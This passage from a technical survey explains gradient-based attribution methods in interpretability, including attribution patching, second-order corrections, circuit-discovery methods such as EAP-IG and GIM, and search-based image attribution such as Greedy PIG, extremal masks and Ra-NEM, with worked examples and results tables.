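true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a),

estimated effect = ∇M(a)·δ.

This is gradient × input for an activation, with the corrupted activation as the baseline. Both lines describe the same change, so the difference between them is entirely the gradient's error. A patched model mixes activations from two prompts and may never reach such a state on its own. That is a reason to doubt that activation patching measures a component's importance, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the gradient.

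The method fails completely for some outputs, including the commonly used KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. Without a patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope is also zero and the method estimates zero effect for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore uses outputs such as the logit difference.

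### Weak estimates that still found circuits

Syed and colleagues looked for circuits, small parts of a model that are enough to produce a behaviour. They estimated the effect of each connection (edge) between components and kept the edges with the largest absolute estimates. On a task where a small model completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27).

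Their ranking was still useful. On two of three tasks, it recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did, an automated search that uses activation patching itself. A version of ACDC did better on the third. Recovering a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the others, so large errors in the size of their estimated effects can do little harm. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found by hand may contain mistakes.

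Syed and colleagues found that the line of best fit between estimates and true effects had a slope of 0.531, and concluded that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But the slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the estimates and the true effects were about equally spread out. The slope is therefore shallow because the correlation is weak. With a weak correlation, the largest estimates tend to be too large, but the method doesn't double all of them. Syed and colleagues have better evidence of overestimates for the outliers. When they moved these activations gradually from clean to corrupted, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

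### Saturated attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues worry more about underestimates than overestimates. They use attribution patching as a filter and then patch the highest-ranked components, which exposes overestimates but leaves components with estimates near zero unchecked. They trace many of these underestimates to two causes and correct for them in a method called AtP*.

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query with each token's key to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and set how much information the head takes from each token. If one token already has almost all the weight, a patched key can lower that weight a lot while the gradient predicts almost no change, as with the saturated "dog" probability. AtP* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention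 weights onwards. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total effect is about 0.005, a hundredth of the true effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect breaks the cancellation.

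In tests on Pythia, a family of open models built for research, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking layers helped less when the results were averaged over many prompts, because a component's effects rarely cancel out on all of them. Neither correction guarantees that AtP* finds every important component, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components and compare groups with and without a given component. If the effects in a group roughly add up, this gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that AtP* has missed.

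The reliability of attribution patching can vary widely between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions given to two robot-control models, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched layers in the part of each model that generates movements. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5, which was not statistically significant. When the directions were reversed, π0.5's estimates for four layers were close to zero or slightly positive, although the true effects were clearly negative.

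Leaving out the reversed directions raised π0.5's correlation only to 0.097, so they do not explain the failure. Size alone can't explain the difference between the models either. Nanda had suspected that gradients would do worse on components as large as a whole layer, where patching makes a large change, but Wulff and Cangelosi patched whole layers in both models. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Anyone who applies attribution patching to a new model should therefore patch a sample of its components first.

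### Several steps and curvature

The function M(t) = tanh(2t), an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, shows what can go wrong and how extra steps help. As t moves from 0 to 1, M increases by 0.964. The slope at t = 0 is 2, so one gradient predicts an increase of 2.

Re-linearising at the start of each of four equal steps gives slopes of 2, 1.57, 0.84 and 0.36. Each slope applies to a quarter of the distance, so the predicted change is 1.19. A second-order step of length s also accounts for curvature by adding ½M″s², where M″ is the second derivative at the start of the step.

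| Number of steps | Predicted by first-order steps | Predicted by second-order steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

With one step, the curvature term changes nothing because the curvature at t = 0 is zero, as the curve is steepest there. The second and later steps start where the curve is flattening, so the correction works.

Placing the gradients well can help just as much. Two gradients taken at the midpoints of two equal steps, t = ¼ and t = ¾, give a predicted change of 0.967. This is closer to the true change than the prediction from four second-order steps, which take eight backward passes.

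### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply second-order steps to language models. They divide the true effect into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ.

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at a. The product δᵀHδ multiplies each second derivative by the changes in its two variables and sums the results. Φ is the remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the patch, |Φ| is at most L‖δ‖³/6, so Φ shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller but can dominate when the change is large.

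An activation of 1,000 numbers has a Hessian with a million entries, but the correction does not require computing them all. The user computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and runs a second backward pass to differentiate the result with respect to a. This gives the Hessian-vector product, Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of Hδ and δ. On the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

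The same quantities give a reliability score for each estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M·δ|.

A score near 0 means the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score near 1 means the correction could cancel or double it. On Pythia-410M, flagging every estimate with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had an error that large.

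The score can also miss large errors. For tanh(2t) from 0 to 1, R is zero, the best possible score, although the estimate is more than twice the true change. From 1 to 0, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.14, the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.41, and R is 1.9. The score detects the error in this case because the function is curved at the starting point.

The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is much easier to compute than the curvature of the output, but Zhang and Wang show that it is a poor substitute. The curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%. Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, which limits local repairs like those in AtP*. In Zhang and Wang's own implementation on Pythia-410M, AtP* lowered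 the median error for neurons from 35.2% to 33.8%, while the Hessian correction lowered it to 11.7%.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each. This takes 2K backward passes, and the upper bound on the remaining error falls as 1/K².

### Results on language models

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They took the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of all the true effects. In the table, "names" is the task with Mary and John, "years" is the task of giving the end year of a war that began in a given year, and "facts" is the task of completing factual statements. The last column is a path sum for each head, which averages ten gradients between the clean and corrupted activations while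 everything outside the patch stays clean.

| Model and task | One gradient | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Path sum, ten gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
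| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |
| Backward passes per head | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

On the name task, five steps removed most of the error for GPT-2, Qwen and Llama. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, while a single second-order step estimated 0.404 and ranked it 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so a user would have known to check it.

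In Pythia-410M, using only one step more than doubled the error because the patches were so large that the remainder Φ outweighed the correction. Using five steps brought the error only slightly below that of the plain gradient.

Second-order steps and path sums were about equally accurate for the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang compared them statistically on nine model and task pairs. Second-order steps were more accurate on two, by a fraction of a percentage point, and the methods tied on the other seven. They also emphasise that on Pythia-410M's name task, five second-order steps had a lower error (18.0%) than a path sum with 35 gradients (18.5%). But the path sum with only ten gradients had an error of 17.3%, so this is weak evidence that second-order steps are more efficient.

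That comparison also leaves some errors unexplained. A path sum that moves only one head should approach the head's true effect as the number of gradients grows, for the same reason that Integrated Gradients is complete, but on Pythia-410M more gradients made it slightly worse. On facts, five second-order steps hardly improved on one for Gemma-2-9B, and for Gemma-2-2B the two methods ended at almost the same error, about 41%. Both methods may be estimating a slightly different patch from the one used in the reference runs, or very abrupt changes along the path could be responsible. Comparing each head's path sum with the output at the two ends of its path would distinguish these explanations. Until someone does this, the large errors on facts don't show that factual recall is too curved for gradients.

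### When a correction costs more than the answer

Ten gradients for one head take ten forward and ten backward passes, while activation patching gives the head's exact effect in one forward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that path sums for every head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task. This makes path sums a poor alternative to patching the heads directly. Even one head's second-order correction needs its own extra backward pass, which usually takes longer than a forward pass.

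Corrections save time only if many components share one Hessian-vector product, which is how Zhang and Wang explain their method's speed on large models. But a shared product also includes interactions between the components. For the earlier function x₁x₂, it reduces the gradient's prediction for each feature from 1 to ½. These predictions equal the Integrated Gradients scores, which are correct when both features move together but not when only one does.

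Zhang and Wang also propose correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. On GPT-2's name task, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, using 28% of the computation. But a user with a short list of suspicious heads could instead patch those heads and get their exact effects.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Exact measurements of some components can improve the estimates for unpatched ones. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang observe that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. Their method, Guided-AP, estimates this shared error from a sample of exact measurements.

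The method first sorts the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates and patches an equal number from each. It then adds the median error of this sample to the estimate for every unpatched component. It uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates, and replaces those estimates with the exact effects.

The median is useful because a few components have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.60, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.136. Adding the mean would make most of the other estimates worse.

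The sample of patched components also has to be representative. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues patched only the components with the largest estimates and used the median error of those estimates to correct the rest. This increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the name task with Gemma-2-9B.

With 256 measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% lower average error on Gemma than spending the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, its error was 14% to 18% lower. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction mainly helps people who need the sizes of the smaller effects.

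The time saved depends on the task and the accuracy required. On the name task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the total error below 1% of the total effect, while patching the largest estimates alone took 16.4 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, patching alone was faster, taking 0.4 seconds compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP. On facts, Guided-AP only reduced the error to 1.2%.

Guided-AP can also use a few calibration prompts to correct a component's average estimate over thousands of later prompts, because its error often recurs within a task. On facts, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the later prompts. Averaging the exact effects from the calibration prompts gave errors 6 to 15 times larger than those of the corrected estimates, because effects vary more between prompts than errors do.

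The correction does not always help. On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error of the averages by 52%. The calibration measurements had favoured components with large estimates, whose errors on those prompts were not typical. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that learns from shared Hessian-vector products and gives each component's change a random sign, so that interactions cancel on average. This version improved the averages on the name task, but on facts it was less accurate than exact measurements.

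### Accurate effects and good circuits

Better estimates for individual components do not necessarily lead to better circuits. To test a circuit, researchers leave its edges intact and overwrite all the others with their corrupted activations. Let b be the output on the clean prompt, b′ the output on the corrupted prompt, and m the output when only the circuit is intact. The circuit's faithfulness is

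(m − b′) / (b − b′),

which is 1 if the circuit reproduces the model's output. This test changes thousands of edges at once, whereas activation patching measures the effect of each edge alone.

Hanna and colleagues adapted Integrated Gradients to this problem in EAP-IG. They move the prompt in small steps from its corrupted version to the clean one, average the gradients along the way, and multiply each edge's average gradient by the change in its activation. All the activations move together, so the same five steps provide the gradients for every edge. Moving each edge's activation separately would require separate gradients for each of the 32,491 edges in the smallest GPT-2 model.

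EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those found by edge attribution patching, the single-gradient method of Syed and colleagues, on all six tasks tested. The difference was largest on subject-verb agreement, where edge attribution patching needed about 1,000 edges to produce a circuit that worked at all. It gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, and the circuit fails without that edge.

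EAP-IG ranked roughly the top 50 edges better than the single gradient did, and these edges matter most for a small circuit. The single gradient ranked the full set of edges better. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the true effects, but its total error was not consistently lower, so more accurate estimates of effect sizes do not explain its success.

Exact effects did not always produce the best circuits either. On the name task, their circuits reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. But on the task of naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", a version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and exact effects did not.

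*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests circuits of many sizes and summarises their faithfulness in two numbers. CPR is the average faithfulness across sizes, so higher is better. CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model perform a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the parts that hurt its performance.

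CPR can rise above 1 if a circuit leaves out edges that push the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe the same phenomenon within a single activation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. When the changes are small, the effects of patching each part of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. Methods that train a patch to have a large effect favour such parts, so a larger effect is not better evidence that the part explains the behaviour.

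Zhang and Wang report both numbers for three methods, with CPR first and CMD second:

| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
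| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

The second-order steps had the best CPR and CMD in five of the six rows, so more accurate effects for individual edges often help. On Gemma's name task, EAP-IG had by far the highest CPR, but the single gradient had the best CMD. The two metrics are computed on different circuits, because the evaluation keeps the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

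### Changing the gradient to find circuits

Other methods alter the backward pass, as the soft pullback does for images. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing an output among the parts of a network. In the backward pass, it treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants and replaces the slope of a neuron's activation function with the function's output divided by its input. It takes the same number of passes as attribution patching.

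Applying this last rule to tanh(2t) at t = 1 gives a coefficient of 0.964, which correctly predicts the fall when t moves to 0. The gradient at t = 1 predicts a fall of 0.14. But as t approaches 0, the coefficient approaches 2, so the prediction for a move from 0 to 1 has the same error as before. The rule is exact for replacing an activation with zero, but patching usually replaces it with another value.

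RelP still did well on the name task, where its correlation with the true effects was 0.956 for the MLPs of GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also found that RelP produced good circuits for Llama 3.1, with the best CMD on three of MIB's tasks and the second best on the other two.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, deliberately estimate a different effect. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens and reads values of 1, 1 and 0 from them. If the first token's score is suppressed, the softmax moves its weight to the second and the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if both scores are suppressed. Each token's effect on its own is zero, as with the redundant features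 described earlier, but a circuit that left out both would fail.

The GIM method estimates what would happen if several scores changed together. It flattens the softmax in the backward pass, so tokens with different values receive some weight and the slopes no longer cancel. Like RelP, it holds the normalisation factors constant.

GIM also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same activation. In Edin and colleagues' example, an activation of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the activation to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full change once through the query and again through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. For smaller changes, halving can make the estimate worse. If the activation falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100,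 while the full gradient predicts a drop of 120 and the halved gradient predicts 60.

Edin and colleagues report that GIM found the best circuits on MIB among the methods they compared, but Zhang and Wang found that it estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than attribution patching on 12 of 13 model and task pairs. On GPT-2's name task, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for the plain gradient. GIM is therefore a reasonable choice for proposing a circuit, which the user can then test as a whole, but a poor one for predicting the effect of patching a single head.

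## Recomputing after each change and searching for the change directly

Integrated Gradients and attribution patching need a changed input that the user has already chosen. Someone looking for the smallest part of a photograph whose removal stops a classifier from recognising a dog hasn't chosen one yet. They could delete features in the order given by a single attribution, but each deletion can alter how much the remaining features matter. Recomputing the attribution after each deletion accounts for this. They could also search for the change directly.

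### How a ranking goes out of date

Consider f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 0.9). The output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so gradient × input gives x₁ a score of 1, which is the predicted fall in the output when x₁ is set to 0. The output falls by only 0.1, because x₂ becomes the larger value. Recomputing the gradient at the new input, (0, 0.9), gives (0, 1), so x₂ now has a score of 0.9, which is exactly how far the output falls when x₂ is also set to 0.

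Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as the original gradient, 1 and 0, because x₁ is the larger value everywhere on the line. More steps along the line would not help, since x₂ only matters at inputs where x₁ is smaller.

The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the output also includes a minor third feature, f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.05x₃, and the input is (1, 0.9, 1). The original scores are 1, 0 and 0.05, so x₂ ranks last.

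| Number of features deleted | Output, original order (x₁, x₃, x₂) | Output, recomputed order (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With two deletions, the original ranking lowers the output by 14% and the recomputed one by 95%.

### Greedy PIG

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, apply the same idea to Integrated Gradients, which they call path integrated gradients, or PIG. Their algorithm restores features instead of deleting them:

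1. Set every feature to its baseline value.
2. Move all the unselected features together from their baseline values to their input values, and add up each one's slopes along the way.
3. Select the features with the highest sums, and record those sums as their scores.
4. Fix the selected features at their input values, return the others to the baseline, and repeat from step 2.

The output is usually the probability of the class the network predicts for the full input. A subset of the features can raise this probability above its original value, so Axiotis and colleagues also propose an output that measures how closely all the class probabilities match the original ones.

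The Greedy PIG paper proves two results about the weaknesses of a single round of scoring. One concerns redundant features, where the output depends only on whichever of several copies has moved furthest from the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the copies equal scores. (The copies are tied along the whole path, so the gradient doesn't strictly exist there, and the result assumes that the software divides the slope equally.) If nine copies split a total score of 10 equally and another feature scores 1, a one-shot ranking lists all nine copies before the other feature. Greedy PIG selects one copy, the rest then score zero, and the other feature comes second. This works only if each round selects few features, because a round that selects many can still pick several copies.

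The other result compares a feature's path score with its marginal gain, which is the rise in output when that feature alone moves from the baseline to its input value. The difference is at most

½ · max |Σⱼ≠ᵢ Hᵢⱼ|,

where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to how far features i and j have moved, and the maximum covers all features i and all points between the baseline and the input. Without interactions, the path score equals the marginal gain. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each path score is ½, each marginal gain is 0 and H₁₂ is 1, so the difference is as large as the limit allows.

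A path score can be more useful than the marginal gain when the two differ. Let f = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ at (1, 1, 1), and suppose the user can restore only two features. The best choice is x₁ and x₂, which gives an output of 1. A search that follows marginal gains restores x₃ first, because x₁ and x₂ have no effect on their own, and it ends with an output of 0.1. The path scores are ½, ½ and 0.1, so Greedy PIG selects x₁ and then x₂, whose score rises to 1 once x₁ is restored. The recorded scores of ½, 1 and 0.1 add up to 1.6, but the output rises by only 1.1. Greedy PIG therefore does not satisfy completeness, and its scores are best read as a ranking.

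Sequential Gradient, a version that needs less computation, replaces the path sum in each round with one gradient, taken with the selected features at their input values and the rest at the baseline. Axiotis and colleagues found it competitive, but it fails on this example, selecting x₃ first because the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are both zero at the all-zero baseline.

The Greedy PIG paper compares its method with one-shot methods on 1,466 photographs by keeping the highest-scoring colour values, turning the rest grey, and plotting the median class probability against the number of values kept. On MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, the area under this curve was 0.26 for Integrated Gradients, 0.44 for a version averaged over noisy images, and 0.85 for Greedy PIG. Integrated Gradients used 2,000 steps and Greedy PIG used 100 rounds of 20 steps, so both computed 2,000 gradients. For one photograph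 of a tabby cat, the probability of "tabby" was 0.00003 when Integrated Gradients chose which tenth of the values to keep and 0.997 when Greedy PIG did.

Greedy PIG selects features to raise the same probability that this test measures, so a large lead was likely. It also did better than Integrated Gradients on a test that it does not optimise for. Axiotis and colleagues joined four photographs into a grid and checked whether most of the top 15,000 attribution values for a class fell on the photograph of that class. This happened 83% of the time for Greedy PIG and 66% of the time for Integrated Gradients, though they tested only 25 grids.

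The gain was much smaller on Criteo, a dataset of ad clicks. Axiotis and colleagues used attributions from many Criteo examples to choose input features, then trained new networks on those features alone. With 30 features, the prediction loss was 0.4533 for Integrated Gradients, 0.4509 for Greedy PIG with five gradients per round, and 0.4508 for Sequential Gradient. All three used the same amount of data, so Greedy PIG's path sums were no better here than Sequential Gradient's single gradients.

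### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi search for the change directly. They give each pixel a mask value mᵤ, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a blurred version, and look for the mask that minimises

λ · Σᵤ (1 − mᵤ) + f(masked image).

The first term adds λ for each deleted pixel, and f is the probability of the class. They call this the deletion game. The preservation game minimises λ · Σᵤ mᵤ − f(masked image) to find the smallest region that keeps the probability high. Both use gradient descent, computing a new gradient after every small adjustment to the mask.

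Without further constraints, the search finds masks that exploit artefacts of the network. Some had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and others had sharp marks in the sky instead of covering the pole that the network was supposed to recognise. These patterns lower the probability much as the small input changes used in adversarial training do, but they reveal little about which objects the network relies on in ordinary photographs.

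Fong and Vedaldi restrict the search in several ways. They optimise a coarse 28 × 28 mask and enlarge it, penalise differences between neighbouring values, and shift the mask at random by a few pixels so that it cannot depend on exact positions. They also prefer blur to noise or a constant colour, because those two create sharp contrasts more easily. To check the results, they simplify the finished masks and apply them to 5,000 images with all three kinds of replacement. The class probability falls quickly with each kind, which is good evidence that the masks cover regions that matter and that their effect does not merely come from one kind of replacement.

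Fong and Vedaldi also measured how small a box they could blur and still lower the class probability by 80% to 99%. The masks led to smaller boxes than the heat maps from other methods, which included the plain gradient but not Integrated Gradients. The masks had little or no advantage at locating whole objects. Their error was 43% to 44%, compared with 42% to 46% for the gradient, depending on how Fong and Vedaldi turned the maps into boxes. They had not expected the masks to do especially well at this, since the smallest region that matters may be only part of the object, such as a dog's face.

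One mask for "chocolate sauce" highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi covered each object by hand, and covering the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than covering the jar did. A search makes such results easy to check because it produces a specific edit to the image.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticise the earlier objective for adding up quantities with no common unit. Changing the weights on size and smoothness changes the mask, and there is no clear way to say which mask is better. They instead fix the area in advance and search for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the class score highest. To enforce the area, they sort the mask values and penalise any departure from a list of zeros and ones in the right proportion. They repeat the search for several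 areas and report the smallest mask that reaches the score of the full image, calling it an extremal perturbation.

Optimizing each mask takes 1,600 steps, so the standard six areas require 9,600 gradient computations per image, compared with 300 for the original method. Fong and colleagues interpret the result to mean that no smaller mask could reach the same score. This conclusion holds only if the search found the best mask for every area, which gradient methods do not guarantee.

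The masks were tested by checking whether the highest point of the resulting map fell on the right object. Across two datasets and two networks, their success rate was 12 to 22 percentage points higher than the plain gradient's. Grad-CAM, which takes a single backward pass, beat the masks in three of the four comparisons, so the search is hard to justify if the aim is only to point at an object.

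Two searches can also end at different masks for the same image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) therefore optimises three masks independently, for 500 steps each (1,500 per image), and takes the median value at each pixel.

### Searching over regions

Dividing an image into a few dozen regions makes it possible to search without gradients. *Less is More* (2024) treats attribution as choosing a subset of regions, and it reports better deletion and insertion scores than the saliency maps it starts from. On a dataset of bird photographs, it lowered the deletion score of one earlier method by 5.3% and raised the insertion score by 6.1%. (These scores come from the earlier tests of restoring and removing parts of an image in ranked order, so a high insertion score and a low deletion score are better.)

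Greedy region search tries every remaining region, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats. Ranking 64 regions requires testing 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 candidates. Like the search by marginal gains above, it can miss two regions that only matter together.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, try to find such combinations at the start. Their method, TRACE, looks for the set of k regions (eight for image classifiers) that gives the highest class probability when the rest of the image is hidden. TRACE draws 32 random sets, takes the best seven, and makes the regions that appear often in those seven more likely in the next draw. After five rounds, it returns the best set it has tested. Greedy search can then start from that set and rank the remaining regions.

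There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64, and TRACE tests at most 160 of them. Gu and colleagues calculate that if 0.5% of all sets came within 80% of the best score, 160 random draws would include one of those sets 55% of the time. If each round also multiplied the odds of drawing a good set by 1.5, the figure would be 88%. Both the 0.5% and the 1.5 are assumptions, so the calculation shows only that 160 tests could be enough.

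On 100 images, starting greedy search from TRACE's sets raised the insertion score from 0.839 to 0.872 and lowered the number of network runs from about 4,110 to 3,730. Starting from random sets gave scores of about 0.826, so the gain did not come from shortening the greedy search alone.

Greedy search started by TRACE beats gradient methods by much more than it beats plain greedy search. On CLIP RN101, an image network trained with captions, the insertion scores were 0.34 for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, 0.67 for plain greedy search, and 0.69 for greedy search started by TRACE. (Gu and colleagues label the Integrated Gradients result "IG2", the name of a later variant, but cite the original paper.) The highest score, 0.70, came from CoPAIR, a simpler starting method that merges the regions into larger groups and tests the groups alone and in pairs.

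TRACE can also return its set without ranking the other regions. Gu and colleagues applied it to questions that two vision-language models had answered wrongly, such as whether an object was in a picture. Showing the model only the selected regions corrected 94% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's, after about 165 runs per question. Plain greedy search corrected more than 99%, but it took over 4,000 runs and could try every step of its ranking. Because the search looks for regions that make the correct answer likely, its success does not explain why the model answered wrongly from the full picture.

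### Training a network to predict the ranking

All these searches must be rerun for every image. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to predict the result of a search. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged. The second network takes the classifier's internal activations as input and outputs a score for every pixel.

For each training image, Ra-NEM picks a random number k, keeps the k pixels with the highest scores, and replaces the others with zeros, noise or a blurred copy. Training maximises the probability that the classifier then assigns to the class it originally predicted. Averaged over all values of k, this probability is the area under the insertion curve, so the training optimises that area directly.

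Gradient descent can't optimize this objective directly, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the top k pixels the same. Møller and colleagues therefore add random noise to the scores before sorting them. In the backward pass, they also replace the sharp cut-off at the kth pixel with a smooth curve, so that the scores of pixels near the cut-off get a nonzero gradient.

Training used 10,000 images for ten passes, with six values of k per image in each pass, for a total of 600,000 masked images. It took between 12 and 16 minutes on one graphics card. After training, each explanation takes one forward pass through the two networks. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,000 other images, so higher is better. The extremal masks cover 10% of the image. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class probability that remains after the mask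 is applied.

| Network | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | Extremal mask | RISE | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.396 | 0.397 | 0.436 | 0.568 | 0.607 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.158 | 0.332 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.468 |
| VGG16 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.395 |
| ViT | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.384 | 0.336 | 0.506 |
| Seconds per image, ResNet-50 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 0.003 |

Ra-NEM had the highest score on three of the four networks and came fifth of nine methods on VGG16. Møller and colleagues do not report its leads over RISE on ResNet-50 or over Integrated Gradients on ViT as highly significant. They suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a ranking without testing it on the image. The extremal masks were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they select a set of pixels without ranking them.

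A single ranking can give the best set of every size only if each best set contains all the smaller ones. In the example x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, the best single feature to keep is x₃ and the best pair is x₁ and x₂, so no ranking gives both. Gu and colleagues found signs of the same problem in images. Only 43% of the top four regions from a search for eight were also found by a search for four, although some of this difference may come from the randomness of the search. Møller and colleagues accept that nested best sets are unrealistic for many models, but reply that Ra-NEM still learns a ranking that works well on average over all sizes, and that every method with a single heat map makes the same assumption.

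### What a small set leaves out

The result of a search depends on whether it keeps or removes features. In the example max(x₁, x₂) + 0.05x₃, Greedy PIG selects x₁ and x₃, which are enough to produce the full output of 1.05, and gives x₂ a score of zero. But bringing the output close to zero requires deleting both x₁ and x₂.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses separate measures for the two goals. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only the selected features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the selected features are removed, so higher is better. Keeping only x₁ lowers the output by 0.05, and removing it lowers the output by 0.1, so x₁ is almost sufficient by itself but far from comprehensive.

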